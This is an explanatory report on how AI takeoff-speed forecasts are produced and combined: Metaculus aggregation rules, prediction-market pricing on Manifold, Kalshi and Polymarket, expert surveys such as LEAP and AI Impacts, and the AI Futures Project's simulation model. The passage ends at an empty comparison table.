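On a yes-or-no question such as 736, about whether world output will double over four years before it doubles in one, each person submits a single probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. Metaculus uses the same recency weights but takes a weighted median, the probability with half the weight on either side. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the combined forecast is 60%. If the person who forecast 60% withdraws, the combined forecast falls to 50%, halfway between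 the remaining two.

A median does not depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are. If the forecasts are 1%, 50% and 80%, the median is 50%, and it would still be 50% if the lowest forecast were 0.1%. This protects the result against careless or dishonest forecasts, but it also discards information when a forecaster has a good reason for an extreme view.

Many forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so an 80% chance has odds of 4. This method multiplies the odds from all N forecasters, takes the Nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 1%, 50% and 80%, the odds are about 0.0101, 1 and 4. The cube root of their product, 0.0404, is 0.343, which converts to a probability of 26%. The ordinary average of the three forecasts is 44%.

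If the first answer drops from 1% to 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds falls to 14%, while the ordinary average hardly moves. The geometric mean treats the drop as a tenfold change in odds, which takes as much evidence as going from 50% to 9%. This weight is sensible if the forecaster has the evidence, but it also lets one badly calibrated person pull down the combined forecast, and people can easily be badly calibrated about an unprecedented event.

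On the same set of about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds scored better than the median, which scored better than the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the probabilities scored better still, even though it gives chances of Yes and No that add up to less than 100%. It probably did well because it pulls forecasts towards zero, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that interesting events would happen. It may therefore score worse than the other methods on a different set of questions.

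### Extremizing

Extremizing means pushing a combined forecast away from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 turns odds of 4 (80%) into odds of 8 (89%). The argument for it is that each forecaster has only some of the evidence and hedges accordingly. If ten people have each found a different reason to say 80%, somebody who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a large forecasting project that extremized its volunteers' combined predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's software, documented in *Package ‘aggutils’* (2023), includes an extremized rule as well as the geometric mean of odds.

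Extremizing the geometric mean of odds has had mixed results on Metaculus. A first attempt made the forecasts slightly worse, but a milder version, with a power of 1.5, did better on recent questions. Critics replied that unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, some power will always improve its forecasts in hindsight. By one measure, the Metaculus community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterwards, so a power fitted to the early years would have made later forecasts too extreme. When forecasters chose the power from the previous 100 questions and applied it to later ones, the results over about 200 questions were almost indistinguishable from those without extremizing.

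The argument also weakens when people can see each other's answers. If ten people say 80% because the page already showed 80%, their ten forecasts may rest on only one reason.

Forecasters also have to choose the base rate that the correction pushes away from. MetaculR, a software package for working with Metaculus forecasts, allows a base rate other than 50%, and its documentation cites Sevilla's 2021 finding of a 36% base rate across about 900 Metaculus questions. Changing the base rate can reverse the direction of the correction. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 40% falls to 35% if the base rate is 50%, but rises to 42% if it is 36%. The 57% forecast on question 736 would rise to 60% with the first base rate and 67% with the second. Nobody has a base rate for AI takeoffs, so there is no good way to choose between these figures, and it is probably best to leave the forecast uncorrected.

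Metaculus used to publish a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, that did extremize. According to Metaculus, it weighted people by their past performance and extremized the result to compensate for human biases. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score (a measure of error) was 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. This was a tiny gain for a much more complicated model, and the Metaculus Prediction later fell behind the community prediction. Metaculus retired it in November 2024, but its past values are still available in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer.

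Weighting takeoff forecasts by past performance would have been attractive in principle, since a forecaster's skill is a better reason to give a forecast more weight than how recently it was made. But track records come from resolved questions, which are mostly about nearer and more ordinary events. Someone who is excellent at forecasting elections may have no special insight into what happens after AGI.

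### Two kinds of bracket

On a numeric question, the bracket Metaculus shows covers the middle half of the combined curve. On a yes-or-no question, it covers the middle half of the forecasters' individual probabilities, after weighting, so it shows only how much they disagree.

If everyone on question 9062 submitted the mixture of A and B as their own forecast, the numeric bracket would run from about 6 to 96 months. If the same people were asked whether the gap will be under 24 months, they would all answer 50%, and the bracket would shrink to a single point. The display would look perfectly precise, even though 50% is the most uncertain answer anyone can give to a yes-or-no question.

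If the crowd is instead half A and half B, the numeric bracket stays the same, but the bracket on the yes-or-no question stretches from 9% to 91%. That range would mean that forecasters are split into two camps, not that there is a one-in-two chance that the "true" probability lies between 9% and 91%.

The different rules can also make the same crowd appear to contradict itself. Suppose two forecasters agree with A and one agrees with B, all with equal weight. On the yes-or-no question, their answers are 91%, 91% and 9%, so the community prediction is the median, 91%. On the numeric question, the combined curve averages the same three probabilities and puts only 64% below 24 months. This could explain some of the tension between Metaculus's growth forecasts, since Metaculus takes the median of probabilities for question 736 but averages whole curves for question 7018.

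## How market prices become probabilities about takeoff

Manifold has two markets directly about takeoff speed. One is on whether superintelligence will arrive within six months of AGI, and Manifold's polls will decide the outcome. The other, *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, lets traders bet on several deadlines for a fast takeoff. In February 2026, its prices were 20% for a fast takeoff before 2030 and 84% for one after 2030 or never. Only 20 people had traded, for a total of Ṁ1,700 in mana, the site's play money.

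### What a contract's price means

A yes-or-no contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who gives the event a 60% chance values the contract at 60 cents, so she expects to gain by buying below that price or selling above it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price settles somewhere among the traders' beliefs, and those who risk more money influence it more. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the usual reading, that a price of 14 cents means a 14% chance. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) cites the Congressional Research Service, which applies that reading to liquid markets, where people can trade easily without moving the price much.

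A No contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, so a Yes and a No together are always worth $1. This lets traders profit from inconsistent prices. In March 2025, the fast takeoff market on Manifold had 16 traders and prices of 42% for "before 2030" and 76% for "after 2030 or never", which add up to 118%. Buying No on both would have cost Ṁ0.58 + Ṁ0.24 = Ṁ0.82. At least one of the two contracts had to pay Ṁ1, because a first fast takeoff can't come both before and after 2030. A small bet would have made a guaranteed profit, but too few people had made it to bring the total down to 100%.

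### Who sets the price

Manifold uses an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade at a price set by a formula. In the simplest version, the program holds a pool of *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares and keeps their product constant:

y × n = k

price of Yes = n / (y + n)

Suppose the pool has 100 shares of each kind, so the price of Yes is 50%. A trader spends Ṁ50 on Yes. The program turns her money into 50 Yes and 50 No shares. She keeps the Yes shares, and the program adds the No shares to the pool, then gives her Yes shares from the pool until the product of the two share counts is back to 10,000. The pool now has 150 No shares and 66.7 Yes shares. She has 83.3 Yes shares, bought at an average of Ṁ0.60 each, and the price has risen to 69%. If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same Ṁ50 would have raised the price only to 52.4%. Manifold's own formula adds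 a weight so that a market can start at a price other than 50%.

The size of the pool therefore affects how far one person's bet moves the price. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a bet of Ṁ500 on No took the price from 23% to 15%.

On Kalshi and Polymarket, which use real money, traders set prices by posting offers. If one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange can match them and hold the dollar until the outcome is known. In a filing with the US futures regulator, Kalshi also describes market makers who must keep quoting prices and are allowed larger positions so that they can do it.

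The probability a site displays may not be a price at which anyone can trade. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance that the AI company would be worth between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion when it went public. Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and the displayed 65.5% is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. Some sites report the price of Yes as the probability instead. For Kalshi's contract on OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030, Octagon AI listed Yes at 48 cents, No at 57 cents and an implied probability of 48%, although the midpoint was 45.5%.

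### Building a distribution from deadlines

Contracts with different deadlines give different points on a probability curve. In April 2026, prices on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* implied a 15% chance of AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Subtracting each price from the next gives 11% for 2027 and 18% for 2028 and 2029 together. The remaining 56% covers later or never, and the prices don't show how to divide it. The contracts pay out if OpenAI announces AGI, so the prices partly measure what the company will choose to claim.

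Manifold's *Will we get ASI before 2031?* lists longer ladders for both AGI and superintelligence (ASI). Their prices in April 2025 included these:

| Before the start of | AGI | Superintelligence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 11% | 6% | 5 points |
| 2028 | 29% | 8% | 21 points |
| 2029 | 48% | 13% | 35 points |
| 2030 | 60% | 24% | 36 points |
| 2031 | 63% | 33% | 30 points |
| 2032 | 68% | 41% | 27 points |
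| 2033 | 69% | 47% | 22 points |
| 2034 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| 2035 | 74% | 54% | 20 points |
| 2036 | 76% | 59% | 17 points |

The median date was early 2029 for AGI and the start of 2034 for superintelligence. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, one trader asked why people expected a similar five-year gap when AGI could automate AI research. Others suggested shortages of data, chips and energy, though one of them still thought five years was too long for a median.

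But the ladders don't forecast the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Their prices imply a 60% chance of AGI before 2030 and a 33% chance of superintelligence before 2031. So there must be at least a 27% chance that AGI arrives before 2030 and superintelligence takes more than another year, which means the chance of a gap of a year or less is at most 73%. That chance could also be close to zero, if superintelligence reliably arrives several years after AGI. The prices are therefore consistent with traders thinking a quick takeoff is likely or almost ruling it out.

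The ladders provide more information about the average gap. Any system that counts as superintelligent should also count as AGI, so the difference in each row is the chance that the world is between the two milestones at that date. Adding up these differences over time gives the expected time spent between the milestones from 2027 to 2036, which is about 2.25 years. If the prices are right, the average gap must be at least that long.

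These prices can't all be right. The same page had AGI before 2038 at 79% and AGI before 2039 at 78%, although anything that happens before 2038 also happens before 2039. According to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2032?*, the price for AGI before 2029 had been 56% only a few days earlier, compared with 48% in the table. A fast takeoff before 2030 would require superintelligence by then, but the fast takeoff was at 42% and any superintelligence was at 24%.

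### Markets on takeoff and markets on dates

Even the fast takeoff market mixes speed with timing. Someone who is sure that takeoff will take only a week, but won't start until 2040, should bet on "after 2030 or never". To get a forecast of speed, we have to divide the 20% for "before 2030" by the chance that AGI arrives before 2030. If that chance were 40%, the market price would imply a 50% chance of a fast takeoff if AGI arrives before 2030.

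The few other markets on takeoff are all tiny. Traders in Manifold's *AI Progress Trajectory from 2028 to 2033* bet on whether progress will be linear, exponential or faster than exponential. The last option means that AI has begun to improve itself. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists a market with 12 traders on whether superintelligence will arrive less than a year after AI gains continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use.

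Markets on the date of AGI attract far more traders. They include Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and the older *AGI When*, whose resolution depends on a Turing test.

| Manifold market | Subject | Price | Traders | Amount traded | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff before 2030 | Takeoff and date | 20% | 20 | Ṁ1,700 | February 2026 |
| Progress faster than exponential, 2028 to 2033 | Takeoff | 24% | 7 | Ṁ147 | March 2026 |
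| AGI before 2028 | Date | 15% | 305 | Ṁ150,000 | May 2026 |
| AGI before 2029 | Date | 29% | 249 | Ṁ94,000 | April 2026 |
| *AGI When* | Date | 2036 (expected year) | 1,100 | Ṁ1.1 million | March 2026 |

The price for AGI before 2028 had fallen from 29% in April 2025. A moderator's decision in November 2025 to tie the outcome to that of another market may have caused part of the fall.

Traders have bet real money mostly on questions with early, clear answers. For example, the Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports $6 million of trading on Polymarket about when Anthropic will go public.

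### Money locked up for years

Suppose everyone agrees that a takeoff contract has a 40% chance of resolving Yes, the payout is ten years away, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested today would grow to $1.48 in that time, so a dollar paid in ten years is worth 67.6 cents now. A Yes buyer should pay at most 40% of that, or 27 cents. A No buyer should pay at most 60% of it, or 40.5 cents, and No falls to that price only when Yes costs at least 59.5 cents. At any Yes price between about 27 and 59.5 cents, nobody wants to buy either side.

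In general, for a probability *p*, an interest rate *r* and a wait of *T* years, the band runs from

p / (1 + r)^T  to  1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

The range of prices at which neither Yes nor No beats earning interest elsewhere is equally wide at every probability. At 4% interest, the range for a $1 contract is about 4 cents wide if the contract takes one year to resolve, 18 cents for five years, 32 cents for ten and 54 cents for twenty. This especially affects a contract on the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because No can't pay out until AGI has arrived and the time limit has passed.

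Traders who disagree enough can still trade. The two sides must together put up the dollar that the winner will collect. With a ten-year wait at 4% a year, they will only do this if the Yes buyer's probability is at least 48 percentage points higher than the No buyer's.

A trader doesn't have to wait for the outcome, since she can sell her contract once others agree with her. This lets prices respond to news, but it makes the contract partly a bet on what later traders will think, and they face the same wait for the outcome.

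Interest on positions narrows the band. If the exchange invested the stakes at 3% a year and gave the winner the proceeds, the band in the ten-year example would shrink to between 36 and 45.5 cents, and at 4% it would disappear. Lending traders half of their stake without interest would also narrow the band, to between about 32 and 52 cents. Manifold has at times lent traders part of the mana they had staked. Mana earns no bank interest, but traders who tie it up in a long market can't use it in markets that pay out sooner.

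Kalshi has paid interest on open positions, which may explain prices that would otherwise look odd. The dataset *kalshi scraper* includes a market on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099 or his death, whichever comes first. In April 2026, a No contract cost about 90 cents. Without interest, someone certain he would never go but expecting to wait thirty years for the payout should have paid only about 31 cents.

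Prices in the fast takeoff market can stay wrong because traders have little financial reason to correct them. In February 2026, "before 2025" was still at 1.3% and "before 2026" at 1.2%, although both deadlines had passed. A trader betting on No would have made about 1% and might have had to wait until 2032 for it. If money earned 4% a year elsewhere, even a 20% price on an impossible event would not have been worth correcting over six years.

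### Winnings that may be worthless

A fast takeoff could kill everyone, or it could make goods so abundant that a few extra dollars hardly matter. In either case, a correct bet on Yes would earn little of value. Suppose traders think a fast takeoff has probability *p* but would value a dollar after one at only a fraction *v* of its value otherwise. Ignoring delays, they should be indifferent between Yes and No at a price of

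pv / (pv + 1 − p)

If *p* is 40%, the price is 25% when *v* is one half and about 6% when *v* is one tenth. A low price could therefore come from traders who think a fast takeoff is quite likely.

Traders on Manifold discussed this problem in a market that included the end of humanity as an answer. One trader pointed out that you can buy shares in that answer at a low price and sell them when others push the price up, without holding them until the market resolves. That works only while somebody still wants to buy, and the price can still stay far below the true probability.

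The bias could also go the other way. Someone who expects a takeoff to destroy their job might buy Yes as insurance, because they would need the money more afterwards. People who own shares in AI companies, or work for them, may stand to gain a great deal from rapid progress. They might buy No to hedge against slow progress, which would lower the price, or buy Yes to make the technology look more imminent to investors. Nobody knows which of these motives is strongest.

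When few people trade in a market, it takes little money to move the price. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026) cites research by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a Washington nonprofit, finding that relatively small bets can shift political markets. Kalshi and Polymarket reply that other traders quickly correct such moves. Quick correction is plausible for a Senate race with tens of millions of dollars bet on it, but much less so for a takeoff market with 20 traders.

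### Whether real stakes help

The main argument for markets is that they pay people to find errors. A Metaculus user with a better theory of takeoff gets points and a small weight in the crowd forecast, while a trader with the same theory can bet heavily and profit if others come to agree. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that even insider trading should make prices more accurate, although it hurts the other traders. For example, an employee who knew that her laboratory had automated most of its research could move the price in a takeoff market a long way by trading on it.

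Some evidence suggests that traders respond to these rewards. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of one forecasting company claims that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If true, this shows that careful forecasting can be profitable, but also that the prices contained large errors. The Straits Times mentions a 2025 Vanderbilt University paper that analysed nearly 2,500 markets on the 2024 US election, and says that academic studies have generally found prediction markets well calibrated.

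The headline figures are weaker evidence. After the 2026 midterms, Kalshi claimed that the favourites in its markets had won 98% of the races decided so far. Ross Dalke, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected that many of those races were easy to predict, according to UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*. Traders missed badly in some harder contests, and The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* reports that they gave Francesca Hong a 95% chance in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which she lost. The advocacy group Campaign for Accountability studied Kalshi's odds in 645 primaries and found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30% more often than the prices implied, HR NEWS reports.

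These markets all used real money and resolved within months. Manifold's takeoff markets do neither, and the sums at stake are too small to pay for much research. Traders there do correct some errors, but slowly. The fast takeoff prices at one point added up to 118%, and eleven months later they still added up to 104%.

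## Expert panels, forecasting teams and published models

Most surveys of experts and forecasters measure things that would cause a takeoff or follow from one, rather than its speed. One research group has built a simulation that produces a distribution of takeoff times, which is more or less directly comparable to Metaculus's figure of 28.1 months.

### Whether AI research will speed up

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, but only five had a research background in the field, and METR warns that they don't represent AI experts in general.

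The main question was whether AI progress will triple in speed. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" will grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute combines the computing power behind a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a developer doubles the computing power and halves the amount its algorithms need for the same performance, effective compute quadruples. No single benchmark can compare models with very different capabilities, so the question relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge the models' economic value.

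The median expert put the chance of a tripling at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration was most likely in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. They thought a similar acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely.

Participants also answered on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. METR concludes that observing this ability would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. But nearly all the change came from the superforecasters, so the result is weak evidence that the experts regard month-long projects as a turning point. The experts reacted much more strongly to the assumption that an expert panel had agreed AI could replace human researchers.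 In that case they thought a tripling more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

Someone can give a low answer to this question and still expect a fast takeoff. For example, someone who expects an explosive takeoff in 2029 should answer No, because the two-year period has to end before 2029 and so has to begin by the start of 2027. If 2027 brings only as much progress as a typical year between 2018 and 2024, 2028 has to bring five years' worth for the answer to be Yes.

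The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed that progress had tripled, or even increased tenfold, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. The two groups could therefore agree about the speed of AI research and still disagree about whether the world was going through a takeoff.

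With eight experts, each median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth ranked answers, so it can shift if one person changes their answer. METR also reports that participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

AI companies have automated much more of their research since the pilot. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives figures from November 2026, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company was merging. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. These figures come from the companies themselves and measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster progress has become. If people still do the slowest steps, a company could automate most of its coding without tripling the pace of its research.

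### What LEAP's panelists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, is much larger than the pilot. The institute's summaries of the two waves most relevant to takeoff include forecasts of AI's inputs, abilities and effects, but no median for takeoff speed.

Wave 4, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and development. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Panelists also forecast when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion, which would suggest that AI was doing most of the work. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032.

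The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of 92 gigawatts of capacity for the world's largest data centres by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, or growth of about 17% a year. At that rate, a fast takeoff before 2031 would have to come mainly from better software and chips, which is roughly what participants in the METR pilot thought too.

The institute ran Wave 8 in April and May 2026. Some questions covered METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. When the survey began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030.

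Those two medians imply a marked slowdown. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires a doubling about every seven months. Growing from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, yet the median expert allowed at least three years for them, or about 29 months per doubling. This slowdown may not be any one expert's considered view, because the medians come from separate questions and panelists may not have checked that their answers were consistent. The median superforecaster expected 8 hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

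Panelists also forecast when most of them would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median expert's central year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute appears to take the median expert's answer at each of these points. If so, the 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's uncertainty and, unlike a Metaculus bracket, leaves out much of the disagreement between experts.

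LEAP comes closest to forecasting takeoff by its effects in a question about AI's importance in 2040, rated on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The top level is for changes comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave that level an 11% chance and superforecasters 8.5%. *Introducing LEAP* now makes clear that the 23% figure circulating for "rapid" progress by 2030 is the average expert's prediction of the share of panelists who will choose that scenario.

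### AI researchers and the intelligence explosion

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers on how likely the feedback argument for a fast takeoff is to be broadly correct. In the survey's version of the argument, AI does nearly all research and development, which speeds up progress in AI and other technology. This loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

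Opinion was divided from the start. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, has these answers:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 54% of respondents rated the argument's chance of being right as "about even" or better, compared with 51% in 2016. Both figures include respondents who chose "about even", so neither shows majority support. Only 29% of the 2016 respondents thought the argument more likely right than wrong. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents, of whom 299 answered this question.

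Other questions come closer to forecasting speed by asking what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

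A lognormal curve through those two points would have a median of nearly eight years, and its middle half would run from about 2.6 to 23 years. The conversion is rough because some researchers may have thought a dramatic increase would never happen. The implied takeoff is still much slower than the Metaculus forecast, even though it starts from HLMI, which is far more advanced than weak AGI. The 2016 respondents also answered before modern language models existed.

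The thirty-year figure was still 80% in 2022, when AI Impacts gave a tenfold speed-up as an example of a dramatic increase. The median researcher that year also gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. Someone can hold these views and still give the feedback argument only an even chance of being right, because it requires the speed-up to happen in less than five years.

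AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, focuses on its results about dates and dangers. The researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, but their date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. If two descriptions of almost the same milestone can produce dates 56 years apart, the wording of a takeoff question could easily affect the answers more than a few years of progress in AI.

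The sample also has limits. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in leading venues, and about 10% responded. Researchers at the top AI companies, who can see most directly how much AI is speeding up AI research, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

### A small team that drops its extremes

In 2022, Samotsvety Forecasting, a team whose members have strong forecasting records, combined eleven members' forecasts about AI. For each question, it removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

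Suppose five forecasters give a 2%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90% chance that superintelligence will follow AGI within a year. Dropping the 2% and 90% forecasts gives a combined probability of 21%, while using all five gives 24%.

If the lowest forecaster said 0.01% instead of 2%, the trimmed result would stay at 21%, but the untrimmed one would fall to 10%. Trimming therefore lets Samotsvety use the geometric mean, which has a good record on Metaculus questions, without one extreme answer dominating the result. However, with eleven forecasters, trimming always discards nearly a fifth of the answers.

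Samotsvety's questions covered AI timelines and risks but not takeoff speed. Its combined chance of AGI within twenty years was 32%, with individual answers ranging from 10% to 70%. The five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism (a movement that has long worried about AI risk) before joining the team gave a combined 26%. In a group this small, the result can depend as much on who is included as on how their answers are combined.

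Most members had at least read a long report on AI risk, and some discussed it section by section over several weeks. They had probably studied the subject more than a typical Metaculus user. But people who discuss the same report for weeks may come to share its mistakes, which trimming can't correct.

### Simulating a takeoff

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces a direct guess about takeoff with guesses about its causes. The project's researchers, including Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, built a simulation of AI development with three stages:

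1. AI improves until it can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The researchers call such a system an automated coder.
2. AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. At that point it can do all AI software research without people.
3. AI improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. It must surpass the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

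Takeoff, in this model, is the time from automated coder to superintelligence. Much of it depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes more or less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time *T* and each later one takes *b* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

T × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months with *b* = 0.7, five years with *b* = 1, and thirteen years with *b* = 1.2. Forecasters who disagree moderately about *b* can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be quick or slow.

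The value of *b* depends on two opposing forces. AI's research taste improves, so each experiment yields more, but good ideas also become harder to find. The researchers don't know the strength of either, so they use a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, runs the whole model and records how long takeoff lasts. After many runs, the share of runs in which takeoff finishes within a year is the model's probability of a takeoff that short.

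With the researchers' median inputs, *b* is 1.2 if only research taste improves. But doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and *b* is below 0.7 in 17%. The full model also includes growing computing power and better coding, so takeoff is faster than these values of *b* alone would imply. The outcomes range from a takeoff that lasts a few months once AI can do all the research to an intelligence explosion that loses speed until more computing power arrives.

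With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raises these to 30% and 60% to account for things the model leaves out, such as the possibility that AI automates chip design and production, or that companies shift to research that needs fewer large experiments. The adjustment moves his median from more than three years to between one and three. His 25th percentile is below one year and his 75th is above three.

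In the simulation, inputs that make automation more powerful speed up progress both before and after coding is automated, so early automation of coding tends to go with a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, and suggests that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated so much computing power by then.

### The revision of December 2025

The AI Futures Project published an earlier model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The model's main milestone was a "superhuman coder", a more demanding standard than an automated coder. With median inputs, it put that milestone in January 2027 if AI's time horizon grew faster than exponentially, or September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The December 2025 model puts the same milestone in December 2031, about five years after the first date and three and a quarter years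 after the second.

AI Futures Project breaks the five years down roughly as follows:

- Two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of software research, and a bug had exaggerated the help that early AI systems would give.
- One year comes from including the computing power that experiments need. The old model counted only labour.
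- One year comes from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- One year comes from new estimates of other inputs, mostly those that govern the growth of time horizons.

The researchers say that these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. The new model gives a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the old model's median date, the date by which the old model gave a 50% chance. The old error bars reflected uncertainty about the inputs but assumed that the equations were right, and the equations turned out to have serious faults.

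Lifland had partly allowed for this. The earlier model's output was December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected the model contained unknown mistakes. It did, and the later revision was larger than he had allowed for. He has made a similar adjustment to the new model's forecast for an automated coder, using his judgement to move the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

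The revision also slowed takeoff. It raised *b* from about 0.7 to 1.2, mostly because the researchers now expect AI's research taste to improve more slowly. After a correction in January 2026, the new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median. Kokotajlo trusts the new model less on takeoff than on dates. He doubts the following year will bring much evidence about takeoff, and thinks disputes about how to model it matter more for now than the exact value of any input.

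### The case against the earlier error bars

The pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the earlier model in 2025. One of its main objections was that the model's faster-than-exponential version predicted superhuman coding within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start.

Overestimating AI's current ability shifts a forecast less if each doubling of AI's time horizon is faster than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then *n* doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months. Ten doublings, which multiply the horizon by about a thousand, take 33 months. If a forecast assumed ten doublings were needed but overestimated AI's current ability by a factor of a thousand, ten more would be needed, adding only 11 months. With ordinary exponential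 growth, at five months per doubling, they would add 50.

A model like this can include wide uncertainty about AI's current ability and the ability that superhuman coding requires, yet produce a narrow range of dates. Most of the real uncertainty is about whether the curve has this shape.

The AI Futures Project still prefers a faster-than-exponential curve. Its researchers argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the measured horizon must become infinite. They let users choose an exponential curve instead and describe many of their model's inputs as intuitive guesses. They argue that an explicit model is better than unaided intuition because other people can find its mistakes.

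This is a good defence of building models, but it doesn't justify the old error bars. The argument about tasks of every length shows that the curve must steepen eventually, not that it will do so in the next few years. The choice of curve still matters a lot in the new model. With Kokotajlo's inputs, switching to an exponential curve delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes the faster doubling time of recent models, the date moves back to 2030.

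### How the forecasts compare

The forecasts differ in their starting points. Metaculus starts at weak AGI, the AI Futures Project at an automated coder, and AI Impacts at the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The METR pilot has a deadline but no starting milestone. The LEAP and Samotsvety forecasts in the table are about when AGI will arrive, so they can't be converted into a takeoff speed.

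| Forecast | Who answered | What it measures | How answers were combined | Central answer | Range or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
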